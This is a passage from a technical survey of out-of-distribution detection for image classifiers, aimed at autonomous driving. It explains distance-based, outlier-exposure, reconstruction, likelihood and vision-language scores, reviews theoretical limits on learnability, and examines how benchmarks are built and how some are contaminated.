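The Gaussian assumption can fail. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on each class's features and found that they were not normally distributed. Inverting the covariance matrix can also cause numerical problems, and Hendrycks and colleagues repeatedly got invalid results when they tried the method with 1,000 classes.

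Sun and colleagues dropped the assumption and compared each image directly with the training set. They first divide every feature vector by its length, so that only its direction matters. If $v$ is the resulting vector for the new image and $v_{(k)}$ is its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images, the score is

$$S_{\text{kNN}} = -\lVert v - v_{(k)} \rVert_2$$

A $k$ above 1 stops a single stray training image from making an unusual input look familiar. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They report that nearest-neighbour distance works poorly on a standard classifier's raw features, so dividing by length is essential. Dividing by length also removes the magnitude that helps maximum logit and energy, which suggests that nearest-neighbour distance may catch different unknown images than those two methods do.

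On the same CIFAR-10 network, a nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR95 of 29%, compared with 38% for a Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score's results varied widely between datasets, with 9% of house numbers missed but 84% of Places365 scenes. The nearest-neighbour score missed 28% of the house numbers and 48% of the scenes.

That flexibility requires more memory. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features, so a basic Mahalanobis detector stores ten centres and one matrix, about 270,000 numbers. The nearest-neighbour detector stores a vector for each of 50,000 training images, or 25.6 million numbers. For ImageNet it must store and search 1.28 million vectors, as Gursoy and Mansard point out. Sun and colleagues say that approximate search takes only milliseconds even in very large databases, but a small device in a vehicle may still lack the memory. Developers must also update the stored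 vectors whenever they retrain the network.

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) splits the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each cluster. These limits define a box for each cluster. In the simplest version, a new image's anomaly score is the number of its values that fall outside the best-fitting box for its predicted class. The detector stores only two limits per quantity for each cluster, however many training images there are.

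Both original distance methods are still used as baselines. Gursoy and Mansard include nearest neighbours, and De la Jara and colleagues include Mahalanobis distance.

### Training with outliers

Developers who can retrain the classifier have another option. In outlier exposure, the method of the 2018 paper *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, they collect images that belong to none of the known classes and train the network to give them equal probabilities for every class. For known images $x$ with label $y$ and outliers $x'$, the loss is

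$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is lowest when every probability equals $1/K$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training, the detector can use the largest softmax probability as before, so it runs no slower, but the method requires collecting the outliers and retraining.

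In terms of the logits, the second term for one outlier is $\log \sum_k e^{z_k} - \text{mean}_k z_k$. For logits of (8, 2, 1) it is 4.34, and its minimum for three classes is $\log 3$, or 1.10. Subtracting 6 from each logit gives (2, −4, −5) and the same value of 4.34, because an added constant cancels here too. Outlier exposure therefore trains the network to reduce the sharpness of the logits on outliers, but does not directly control their level.

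Liu and colleagues designed a loss that acts on level instead. They replace the second term with two penalties on the energy $E$, which is low for familiar images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\right]$$

The training loss penalizes known images whose energy is above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers whose energy is below $m_{\text{out}}$. Using a very large set of small web images as outliers, Liu and colleagues reached an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure and 33% for the energy score without retraining.

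Such low figures depend on the outliers. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) proves that the ideal solution to the energy version is equivalent to that of a two-class classifier that separates the training data from the chosen outliers. The network therefore learns how the known images differ from those particular outliers. An object unlike any of those outliers could be classified as either known or an outlier, and Wang and colleagues found that outlier exposure struggled in larger tests. Gursoy and Mansard leave such methods out of their comparison because they require retraining.

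### Reconstruction and likelihood

Some detectors do not use the classifier at all. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Developers train one on ordinary images, on the expectation that it will rebuild unfamiliar content badly. With $\hat x$ as the rebuilt image, the score is the negative reconstruction error:

$$S_{\text{rec}} = -\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2$$

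Reconstruction-based detection needs no class labels, but developers have to train and run a second network. Hendrycks and colleagues note that reconstruction has worked for brain MRI and for finding product defects, where normal images look much alike. Street scenes vary far more in layout and lighting. On their simulated street scenes, an autoencoder had an AUROC of 66%, compared with 89% for maximum logit.

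Likelihood methods train a generative model to estimate the probability density $p_\theta(x)$ of ordinary images and use $S = \log p_\theta(x)$ as the score. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such models gave unknown images a higher likelihood than known ones, even though this seems to be the most direct way to find inputs from another distribution.

### Vision-language scores

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from paired images and text to encode both as vectors in the same space, so a developer can build a classifier from class names. The model encodes one phrase per class, such as "a photo of a lorry", and reuses those vectors for every image. It then encodes each new image and computes the cosine similarity $\ell_k$ between the image and the phrase for class $k$, which measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The classifier uses these similarities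 in place of logits.

The standard score is MCM, which dates from 2022 and is maximum softmax probability applied to the similarities:

$$S_{\text{MCM}} = \max_k \frac{e^{\ell_k / T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j / T}}$$

MCM needs only the class names, and no training images. Because it uses softmax, raising every similarity by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that MCM captures how sharply the similarities peak but discards their overall level. A variant called GL-MCM adds a similar score computed from patches of the image, which can help when the known object fills only a small part of the image.

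At a temperature of 1, energy here measures how well the image fits the class names on average, unlike in an ordinary classifier. Cosine similarities differ from one another by much less than 1, so the energy score is close to $\log K$ plus their average. For similarities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, it is 1.302, while $\log 3 + 0.2$ is 1.299. The best match adds little more to the score than the other classes do, whereas maximum logit still uses the best match alone.

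NegLabel, from 2024, also uses words for things outside the known classes. It takes roughly 10,000 terms from WordNet, a large database of English words, choosing ones far in meaning from the class names. The basic score is the share of softmax weight that goes to the known classes:

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}} = \frac{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{\ell_k/T}}{\sum_{k \in \text{known}} e^{\ell_k/T} + \sum_{n \in \text{negative}} e^{\ell_n/T}}$$

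Suppose a driving system has the classes "car", "lorry" and "pedestrian", and a picture of a ladder has similarities of 0.22, 0.21 and 0.20 to them. At a temperature of 0.01, the picture's MCM score is 0.67. If "ladder" is one of the negative words and has a similarity of 0.30, that word alone lowers the NegLabel score to about 0.0005. The benefit of NegLabel depends on its list containing words close to the unfamiliar object. The text vectors are computed in advance, so each image needs about 10,000 extra short vector comparisons.

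De la Jara and colleagues use MCM, GL-MCM and NegLabel as baselines and find that no single score is best on every set of known classes. They propose a combined score, which converts an existing score, a level score and a sharpness score into percentiles among ordinary images and takes the lowest. An image at the 60th, 55th and 3rd percentiles scores 3, so one low percentile is enough to reject it. The combined score needs a new threshold, because three independent checks that each accept 95% of ordinary images would together accept only about 86%.

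Gursoy and Mansard's *TriScore* combines three scores for ordinary classifiers: energy, how easily the predicted class would change, and how much the output changes when the image is flipped or cropped. It gives more weight to whichever score is most unusual. Each image takes three forward and three partial backward passes, which could be too slow for a camera in a moving vehicle. The combination helped mainly against images altered to mislead the classifier. On ordinary unknown images, seven of the 15 simpler baselines had a higher average AUROC.

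### From one score per image to one per pixel

A driving system needs to know where an unknown object is as well as whether the scene contains one. Its segmentation network labels every pixel, so it produces a separate set of logits $z_k(i,j)$ for each position. Any score based on logits carries over directly:

$$S_{\text{maxlogit}}(i,j) = \max_k z_k(i,j)$$

The result is a map of scores, one per pixel. The images in Hendrycks and colleagues' street benchmark are 720 by 1,280 pixels, so each requires 921,600 decisions. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 9,200 ordinary pixels per image.

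Many of these false alarms lie along the outlines of ordinary objects, where the prediction changes from one class to another. Suppose the logits for road and pavement are 8 and 2 on the road, and 2 and 8 on the pavement. If both are 8 at the kerb, the largest softmax probability drops to 0.5 there, but the largest logit stays at 8. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this is why maximum logit gave fewer false alarms at boundaries than softmax. It still gave many, so the largest logit evidently drops at some boundaries too.

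They also tried using the probability of the "background" class as a score for unknown objects. Segmentation datasets often include this class for everything without a label of its own. On their simulated streets, the score had an AUROC of 59%, not far above chance. The network learns "background" from the unlabelled things in its training images, which may not resemble a new object.

Reconstruction error is already a per-pixel quantity before the detector adds it up, so an autoencoder needs little change. Feature distances take more work. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) takes a feature vector $t_{ij}$ from each position in a segmentation network's internal grid and compares it with a library of such vectors from the training images. The score uses the average distance to the $k$ nearest ones, $r_{(1)}$ to $r_{(k)}$:

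$$S(i,j) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{n=1}^{k} \lVert t_{ij} - r_{(n)} \rVert_2$$

With a grid of 90 by 160 positions and a library of 100,000 vectors, a full search would compute 1.44 billion distances for every camera frame. To run it in a moving car, developers would have to shrink the library or use an approximate search.

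## Arguments about whether the unknown can be detected at all

Most of the detectors described so far learn only from known images, and benchmarks test them on unknown images that somebody has collected. Theorists have asked what a developer can guarantee about unknowns that nobody has collected or described.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues started from a weakness of the linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates one class from the others with a flat boundary. If it is trained to recognize dogs, it labels everything on one side of the boundary a dog, however far it lies from any dog in the training set. If the training data also contain frogs and birds but no raccoons, a raccoon may well fall on the dogs' side. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all training data open space, and argue that a classifier has no good basis for giving a known label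 there.

Open space risk is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the system accepts $x$ as a member of the class and 0 elsewhere. With $O$ as the open space and $S_o$ as a large ball that contains both $O$ and the training examples of the class:

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose images have a single feature, the training images of dogs have values between 0 and 2, and open space is everything more than 1 unit outside that range. If a system accepts values from 0 to 10, 7 of those 10 units are open space, so its risk is 0.7. If it accepts only values from 0 to 4, 1 of the 4 units is open space, and the risk drops to 0.25.

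A system could lower this risk by rejecting nearly everything, so Scheirer and colleagues add the error on the training data, $R_E$, with a weight $\lambda_r$:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

The set of allowed functions, $\mathcal{H}$, matters because, without any limit on it, a function that accepts only a tiny neighbourhood around each training dog would have zero risk on both terms but reject almost every new dog.

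Minimising open space risk does limit the volume of the region a classifier accepts as known. If a score falls steadily with distance from the training data, a threshold on that score keeps this region bounded. *Towards Open World Recognition* (2014) extends this result to weighted sums of such scores and shows that a developer can limit open space risk to any desired level. A Mahalanobis detector, for example, accepts only bounded ellipsoids around the class centres in feature space. A maximum-logit detector can accept features arbitrarily far from the training data, because each logit is a linear function of the features and keeps growing in some direction.

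A detector that accepts only a small part of open space can still miss many unknown objects. If it accepts 1% of the space and 60% of unknown objects fall there, it misses 60% of them. Scheirer and colleagues rely on the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely where there is no reason to prefer one, but real unknowns do not spread evenly over the space. An unknown object close to the training data, such as an abscess that looks like a tumour, lies outside open space, so it adds nothing to open space risk. Scheirer and colleagues call their formula for this risk "only one theoretical possibility" and note that a more precise one would need further assumptions about the unknown classes. Geng and colleagues similarly note that the risk is hard to quantify because the unknown classes are unavailable during training.

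Early implementations also fell short of the definition. Scheirer and colleagues' own method adds a second flat boundary parallel to the first, so a class occupies the slab between them. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (2021) points out that this slab is still unbounded. The problem is harder for neural networks, because "far from the training data" has to refer to the network's internal features. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that only a few shallow models have scores that fall off in every direction, and redefines open space in terms of a network's internal activations. As with OpenMax, limiting open space risk then does not cover unknown images that the network maps onto a known class.

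### When a detector can be learned

Learning theory deals with error rates instead of volumes. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues asked whether a detector trained only on known data can approach the best possible performance as the data grow. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, and its extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), covers AUROC as well as error rates.

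If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is unknown, the error of a detector $h$ is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $R^{\text{in}}$ is its error on known inputs, including wrong class labels, and $R^{\text{out}}$ is its error on unknown ones. Detection is learnable if a single algorithm gets ever closer to the lowest achievable error as its training set grows. It has to do so for every pair of known and unknown distributions under consideration, although it only ever sees samples from the known one.

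Under mild conditions, overlap between the distributions of known and unknown inputs makes it impossible to learn to detect the unknown ones. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of all inputs is unknown, and one kind of image makes up 20% of known inputs and 10% of unknown inputs. Accepting that kind of image adds $0.1\alpha$ to the error rate in misses, while rejecting it adds $0.2(1-\alpha)$ in false alarms. When half of all inputs are unknown, accepting is better (0.05 against 0.10). When 90% are unknown, rejecting is better (0.02 against 0.09). The training data are identical in both cases, so no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, assume that the developer knows $\alpha$, in which case detection can sometimes be learnable despite overlap.

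No method can learn a detector that works for all possible distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that this holds even when performance is measured by AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The problem remains even if the known and unknown distributions do not overlap, because between any two training images lie others that could belong to either distribution, and a finite sample is not enough to determine which. Fang and colleagues proved this for detectors of limited complexity. Garov and Chaudhuri removed that restriction and disproved one of their conjectures by showing that the result holds even if the amount of data needed may vary without limit from one distribution to another.

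Positive results need a further assumption about how the known and unknown inputs relate:

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| Known and unknown inputs never overlap | Not in general |
| No overlap, and only finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
| A fixed minimum distance separates known from unknown | Yes |
| No overlap, and the known or the unknown density is smooth | Yes |

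Digital images formally fall under the finite case, but the theorem does not guarantee that a practical number of training images will be enough. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, can take about $10^{7398}$ values.

The assumption of a minimum distance is more useful. Garov and Chaudhuri use it in a procedure that accepts an input only if no unknown distribution consistent with the data could have produced it. If unknown inputs always lie more than 1 unit from the known ones, and the training examples are at 3 and 5, the detector can safely accept everything from 2 to 6. A known input at 7 causes a false alarm until there is a training example within 1 unit of it. More data therefore reduce false alarms, while misses stay at zero. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector also approaches the best possible error in this setting, given a few technical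 conditions.

Another of their positive results assumes that one of the candidate detectors is perfect and that the density of inputs stays within fixed limits, which prevent unknown inputs from crowding into a tiny region. Under these assumptions, a detector that accepts little open space also misses few of the unknowns there. Low open space risk alone does not guarantee this.

It is reasonable to assume that far-OOD inputs lie at least a fixed distance from the known data. For near-OOD inputs the distributions may overlap, and Fang and colleagues call the feasibility of detecting them an open question. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri reply to such pessimism that detection "works reasonably well in practice", perhaps because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as separation. If so, a high benchmark score depends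 partly on how well separated the benchmark's unknowns are from the known data, and a developer cannot assume the same separation on the road.

### The case against using a classifier

The learnability theorems concern worst cases, but Li and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) argue that detection can also fail in ordinary ones. A classifier learns features that help separate its known classes. An unknown object may differ from all of those classes in some other respect, but training does not encourage the classifier to represent that difference. Its features therefore show whether an image is unusual in the respects it has learned, and its logits show whether it clearly favors one label. Neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution, so a better formula for the score cannot fix the problem.

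A network's features can fail to capture an obvious difference between classes. Li and colleagues demonstrated this by training a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. It classified 95% of test images correctly, but when it was shown dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats. A Mahalanobis detector separated dogs from known images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had only required the network to tell cats from vehicles, and the features it learned for this also fit dogs.

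A network trained on three classes is an easy case, because one trained on many more has to learn finer distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They gave a linear classifier the features of both known and unknown images, labelled as known or unknown. No real detector has such labels for the unknown images it will meet. Even so, the classifier could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from other classes. They also tested DINOv2, a family of models pretrained on an internet-scale image collection. For the largest, ViT-G/14, the error (1 minus AUROC) was still over 5%.

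Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because it shows only what a linear boundary can achieve with those features. Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors have curved boundaries, so they could in principle separate images that a linear classifier cannot. The result is still good evidence that some of the information is missing from the features or hard to extract from them.

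A detector also has to find the useful features among many irrelevant ones. Suppose a network has 512 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and unknown images differ only by a shift of 3 in one of them. Squared distance in that feature alone gives an AUROC of about 0.97. Squared distance over all 512 features has a standard deviation of 32 among known images, and the shift raises its average by only 9, so the AUROC drops to about 0.58.

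Li and colleagues found a similar effect in real networks. They used the unknown images themselves to choose which directions in feature space to keep, and this raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unknowns were poor for others. With one network, the 32 directions that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made Mahalanobis distance worse at detecting textures and pictures of plants and animals. A developer would therefore need to know what the unknowns will be to choose directions this way.

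Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found the same kind of gap in tests that included documents and newsgroup posts. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained with labelled unknowns reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to known data closed the gap. Its size varied greatly. With scientific documents as the unknown class, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.86 against 0.96 for the classifier with labels, but with posts about Macintosh hardware every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60 against 0.88. (Balachandran also traced one apparent failure to a contaminated test, in which the "unknown" class had been in the training data.)

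### Uncertainty about the label

Overlapping features are also a problem for scores based on logits, because the network computes the logits from those features. The warning in *Learning and the Unknown* that "uncertain is not unknown" applies to these scores too.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so more than one label is right. They come from the training distribution, yet networks' predictions for them are unusually uncertain. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC of logit-based scores was only around 0.6. Pictures of striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, yet networks labelled them about as confidently as known images, and all the logit-based scores separated the two about as well as guessing. In a smaller experiment, a network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with the same confidence as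 real trucks.

These examples were selected, but the average results are poor too. Li and colleagues tested 14 models on three sets of unknown images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Maximum softmax probability missed 66.5% of the unknown images on average, and the other logit-based scores missed over 60%.

Large pretrained models were better at detecting unknown images. On ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score missed 77% of unknown images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. In a wider comparison of 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detection. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes is useful, since a model trained on more varied images has more features to use.

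Part of the gain arose because some models had already learned from the "unknown" classes. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that some of the best models had seen in pretraining. Their AUROC jumped, although their accuracy on known classes hardly changed. Their scores therefore do not show how they would handle an object that was also absent from the pretraining data. Broad pretraining may still help a vehicle, because fewer objects will be entirely new to its network.

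### Attempts at repair

Combining features with logits helps only if the two fail on different images. Li and colleagues found that adding a Mahalanobis score to a softmax score improved results on textures for some models but gave no clear advantage on the other two datasets.

Another approach trains several networks, or estimates a range of plausible weights for one network, and treats disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. This disagreement measures uncertainty about the model, which shrinks as training data grows. It would vanish with unlimited data on known objects, even though unknown objects would still exist. In a small experiment with airplanes, dogs and trucks, Li and colleagues found that detection got worse as the training set grew.

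Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. It also made the classifier more than 10% less accurate than ordinary training did at classifying images of CIFAR-10 classes that came from other collections or had added noise, blur and fog. The tests used one network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may not carry over to other systems. But a car needs its classifier to keep working under this kind of covariate shift, so a developer who adopts outlier exposure should check for the same loss.

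A more direct fix is to add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, because they resemble cups, but it could not reliably put hamsters and mice there, because they are closer to porcupines. Li and colleagues conclude that the method works when the training examples represent the unknowns the system will meet, and they consider this unrealistic for driving, where each surprise may be different.

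Developers can specify more than that conclusion implies. Tyres, ladders, animals and fallen cargo are foreseeable on a road, and a network that has learned to reject them is safer than one that has not. But good results on the listed objects do not show how the network will treat an object that nobody thought to list, and the porcupine experiment suggests that it may do worst when such an object resembles a known class.

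### Why a good density model need not help

If classifiers learn the wrong thing, it seems natural to model the known images directly and reject those with low probability density. Bayes' rule shows what this leaves out. With $\pi$ as the share of inputs that are unknown:

$$P(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{(1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x) + \pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

For a fixed $\pi$, this probability rises with the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$. A density model estimates only $p_{\text{in}}$. An image that is rare among known inputs should still be accepted if it is even rarer among unknown ones.

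Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$. Known values come from $N(0,1)$, a bell curve centred on 0 with standard deviation 1, and unknown values come from $N(2,1)$. The logarithm of the density ratio is

$$\log \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = -\frac{(x-2)^2}{2} + \frac{x^2}{2} = 2x - 2$$

so the ideal detector treats larger values as more likely to be unknown. At $x = 2$ the unknown density is 7.4 times the known one, while at $x = -2$ it is about 400 times smaller. The known density is the same at both points, so a detector based on it cannot tell them apart.

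A density model $N(\mu, 1)$ fits the known data perfectly at $\mu = 0$, where its AUROC is 0.855. If $\mu$ moves far to the left, the model fits the known data very poorly but becomes a better detector, with an AUROC of 0.921. Its density then falls steadily from left to right across the data, so it ranks the values as the ideal detector does.

The example depends on knowing where the unknowns are. If they came from $N(-2,1)$ instead, the model with $\mu$ far to the left would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate one would still have 0.855. An accurate density is therefore a reasonable choice when the unknowns could lie on either side, even though it is never the best one for a particular set.

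The same conflict can occur in real models. Li and colleagues fitted the Gaussian clusters used in Mahalanobis distance to the features of an ImageNet network, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with a matrix that does not depend on the data. The fit to known images got worse, but detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. In a series of generative models trained on faces, detection of CIFAR-10 images improved with likelihood up to a point, then declined. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, failed badly at detecting textures after training on ImageNet. It could often reconstruct them accurately although it had never trained on them.

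Density also depends on how finely a model describes its inputs. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 breeds and half show cats of 10 breeds, with all breeds equally common within their species. Each dog breed makes up 0.05% of the images and each cat breed 5%, so a model that captures breeds assigns a typical dog one hundredth the probability of a typical cat, even though the dogs are not unknown. Changing the scale on which a camera records brightness can also change which images have the highest density, but it does not change the ratio in Bayes' rule.

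Some researchers test whether an input is typical, rather than whether its density is high. In a high-dimensional bell curve centred at zero, density is highest at the centre, yet almost all samples lie at a similar distance from it. A point at the centre is therefore atypical in its distance but typical in its average coordinate, which is near zero for most samples. Because the result depends on the property measured, researchers still have to decide which properties matter.

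Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved a more general result in 2021 about detectors that reduce an image to one score. For nearly any such score, a different distribution of images produces exactly the same distribution of scores as the known data. Suppose half the known images are day scenes, half are night scenes, and both groups have the same distribution of scores. A stream of night scenes alone would then trigger alarms no more often than the usual mixture. The proof changes the proportions of images that already occur in the known data. The result is therefore a serious limit on detecting drift, but a weak reason to doubt that a detector can notice an object absent from that data, such as a ladder.

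*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to show that two different unknown distributions can also share the same scores. In experiments with CIFAR-10, several detectors separated known from unknown images well, but their scores distinguished much less well between kinds of unknown images. Instead of a single score, Jaziri and colleagues propose recording several measurements as a diffusion model removes noise from the image.

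### Imperfect alarms and the role of experiment

Letting a detector adapt to the unlabelled inputs it meets in use does not by itself overcome these limits. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that the same unlabelled data can fit two scenarios that require different decisions. Without labels, only an assumption about the unknowns can distinguish them. A cautious method can control false alarms in both scenarios, but it will miss some unknown inputs in one of them.

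An imperfect detector can still be useful. In Li and colleagues' tests, the softmax score caught about a third of unknown images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, whereas a classifier with no detector would have assigned them all to known classes. If the same rates held where one image in 1,000 is unknown, then among 100,000 images the detector would catch about 34 of the 100 unknown ones and raise about 5,000 false alarms. That trade-off could be good if each alarm only made a car slow down slightly, but terrible if each made it brake hard.

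The theorems show that detection is possible when the gap between known and unknown inputs is large enough, but only measurements can show whether a given network's representations of ladders and loose cargo are far enough from those of the road surface. Experiments with several kinds of unknowns, including some that the developers did not use for tuning, can also show whether a detector's success depends on one fortunate choice. Measuring the detector's effect on safety requires tests that include the fallback.

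## Benchmarks built from everyday photographs

Most tests of detectors use public photograph collections, which are free to download and let researchers compare a new detector with dozens of older ones. The meaning of a score depends first on how the unknown images in the test differ from the known ones.

### How the standard tests are built

Tests that hold out some classes of a collection come in several versions. Besides the split of CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, *OpenOOD* lists the same split of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tests that train on 50 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 or on 20 of the 200 in TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet. Results depend on the choice of classes, so researchers average over several splits. Other designs take the unknown images from elsewhere:

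| Test | Known images | Unknown images | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out classes | Some classes of one collection | Its remaining classes | Class |
| CIFAR+10, CIFAR+50 | Four classes of CIFAR-10 | 10 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | Class |
| One dataset against another | All of CIFAR-10 | House numbers, textures, scenes | Class and look |
| Traditional ImageNet test | 1,000 ImageNet classes | iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), Textures | Class and look |
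| OpenOOD v1.5 on ImageNet | The same 1,000 classes | Near: SSB-hard, NINCO. Far: iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Mainly class for near, class and look for far |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark | ImageNet, or some of the types in a collection of birds, cars or aircraft | Other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K, or the remaining types | Class |

The first two designs and the Semantic Shift Benchmark come close to isolating semantic shift. Testing one dataset against another mixes semantic shift with covariate shift. To show how a network responds to this mixture, Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activation at four stages of a network trained on CIFAR-10 classes. Images from held-out classes produced activations similar to those for known images in the early stages, which respond to edges and textures, and differed only in later stages. Activations for house numbers differed in the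 early stages, then became more like those for known images in the later ones.

Vaze and colleagues introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark in 2022. For birds, it divides the unknown species into easy and hard ones by comparing their visual attributes, such as beak shape, with those of the known species. This definition of "hard" does not depend on how existing detectors perform, unlike the definition of "near" in the ImageNet part of OpenOOD v1.5. Using the maximum logit as the score, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 88% on the easy birds and 79% on the hard ones, compared with 94% on the easy cars and 82% on the hard ones.

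Separate tests cover covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but their appearance or setting changes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, while ImageNet-R contains artistic versions of ImageNet objects. In Waterbirds, known birds appear against new backgrounds. Wang and colleagues give a detector credit for flagging these images, reasoning that the classifier is less accurate on them. The largest test in OpenOOD v1.5 instead treats flagging an altered picture of a known class as a false alarm.

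Wang and colleagues proposed outlier-aware accuracy to reconcile the two views. It counts an accepted image as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and a rejected image as correct if it comes from the shifted set and the classifier would have mislabelled it. They average the result over all thresholds. For a network with ordinary training, the softmax score did slightly better, at 0.661 compared with 0.658 for the maximum logit and 0.655 for energy. In AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, softmax did worse by a wider margin, at 73% compared with about 77% for the other two. The maximum logit and energy were better at detecting shifted images, but this didn't improve outlier-aware accuracy.

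### Unknown images that show known things

A more basic fault of the traditional ImageNet test is that many of its "unknown" images show ImageNet classes, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found in *In or Out?* (2023). In *ICONIC-444* (2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger describe two ways this happens. Sometimes the categories overlap, as when an image set has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". In other cases a known object appears by accident, such as an airplane in a picture labelled "sky".

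Contamination worsens a detector's measured performance even when its decisions are correct. Suppose 10% of the images labelled unknown actually show known classes, and a perfect detector scores them just like other known images. When the threshold accepts 95% of known images, the detector also accepts 95% of the contaminated ones, so its FPR95 is 9.5% even though it accepts no real unknowns. Its AUROC is 0.95 because the contaminated images rank as more anomalous than known ones only half the time.

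Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), with 5,879 images in 64 classes. OpenOOD v1.5 includes it among its near unknowns. The traditional four-part test remained in use. In July 2026, De la Jara and colleagues reported another fault in that test, a photograph of an igloo that appears in both Places and the ImageNet validation set. The two copies differ only in file compression.

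They also checked how visually different the four sources are from ImageNet. They used the vision-language model CLIP to measure each image's similarity to the closest of 25,000 ImageNet photographs. They set a similarity threshold that 95% of other ImageNet photographs passed, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of the images from the four "far" sources passed it too. The test is crude because similarity to one neighbour ignores most of what a detector can use, and it does not measure how many images are contaminated. But the result gives little support for calling these sources far-OOD.

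Scores depend heavily on which unknown images the test uses. De la Jara and colleagues found that on the traditional test, MCM, the softmax score for vision-language models, missed 43% of unknown images, and NegLabel, which adds words for things outside the known classes, missed 26%. On the ImageNet test from OpenOOD v1.5, with the same known classes and CLIP model, MCM missed 60% and NegLabel missed 46%.

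### What carries over from one test to another

Wang and colleagues compared out-of-distribution detection with open-set recognition to see whether a good result on one kind of test predicts a good result on the other. For the out-of-distribution tests, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against six external datasets. For the open-set tests, they trained other networks on selected classes of CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The maximum logit and energy scores did well on both, averaging AUROCs of about 94% on the external datasets and 90% on the open-set tests. The softmax score was about one percentage point lower on each.

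The agreement has exceptions. For ordinarily trained networks, GODIN, a version of ODIN with learned settings, had the highest average of any score on the external datasets, at 97.2%. On the open-set tests, which use held-out classes, it averaged 86.2%, below the softmax baseline at 88.9%. ODIN slightly beat softmax on one set of resized scenes but fell far behind on CIFAR+10, with 81% against 94%.

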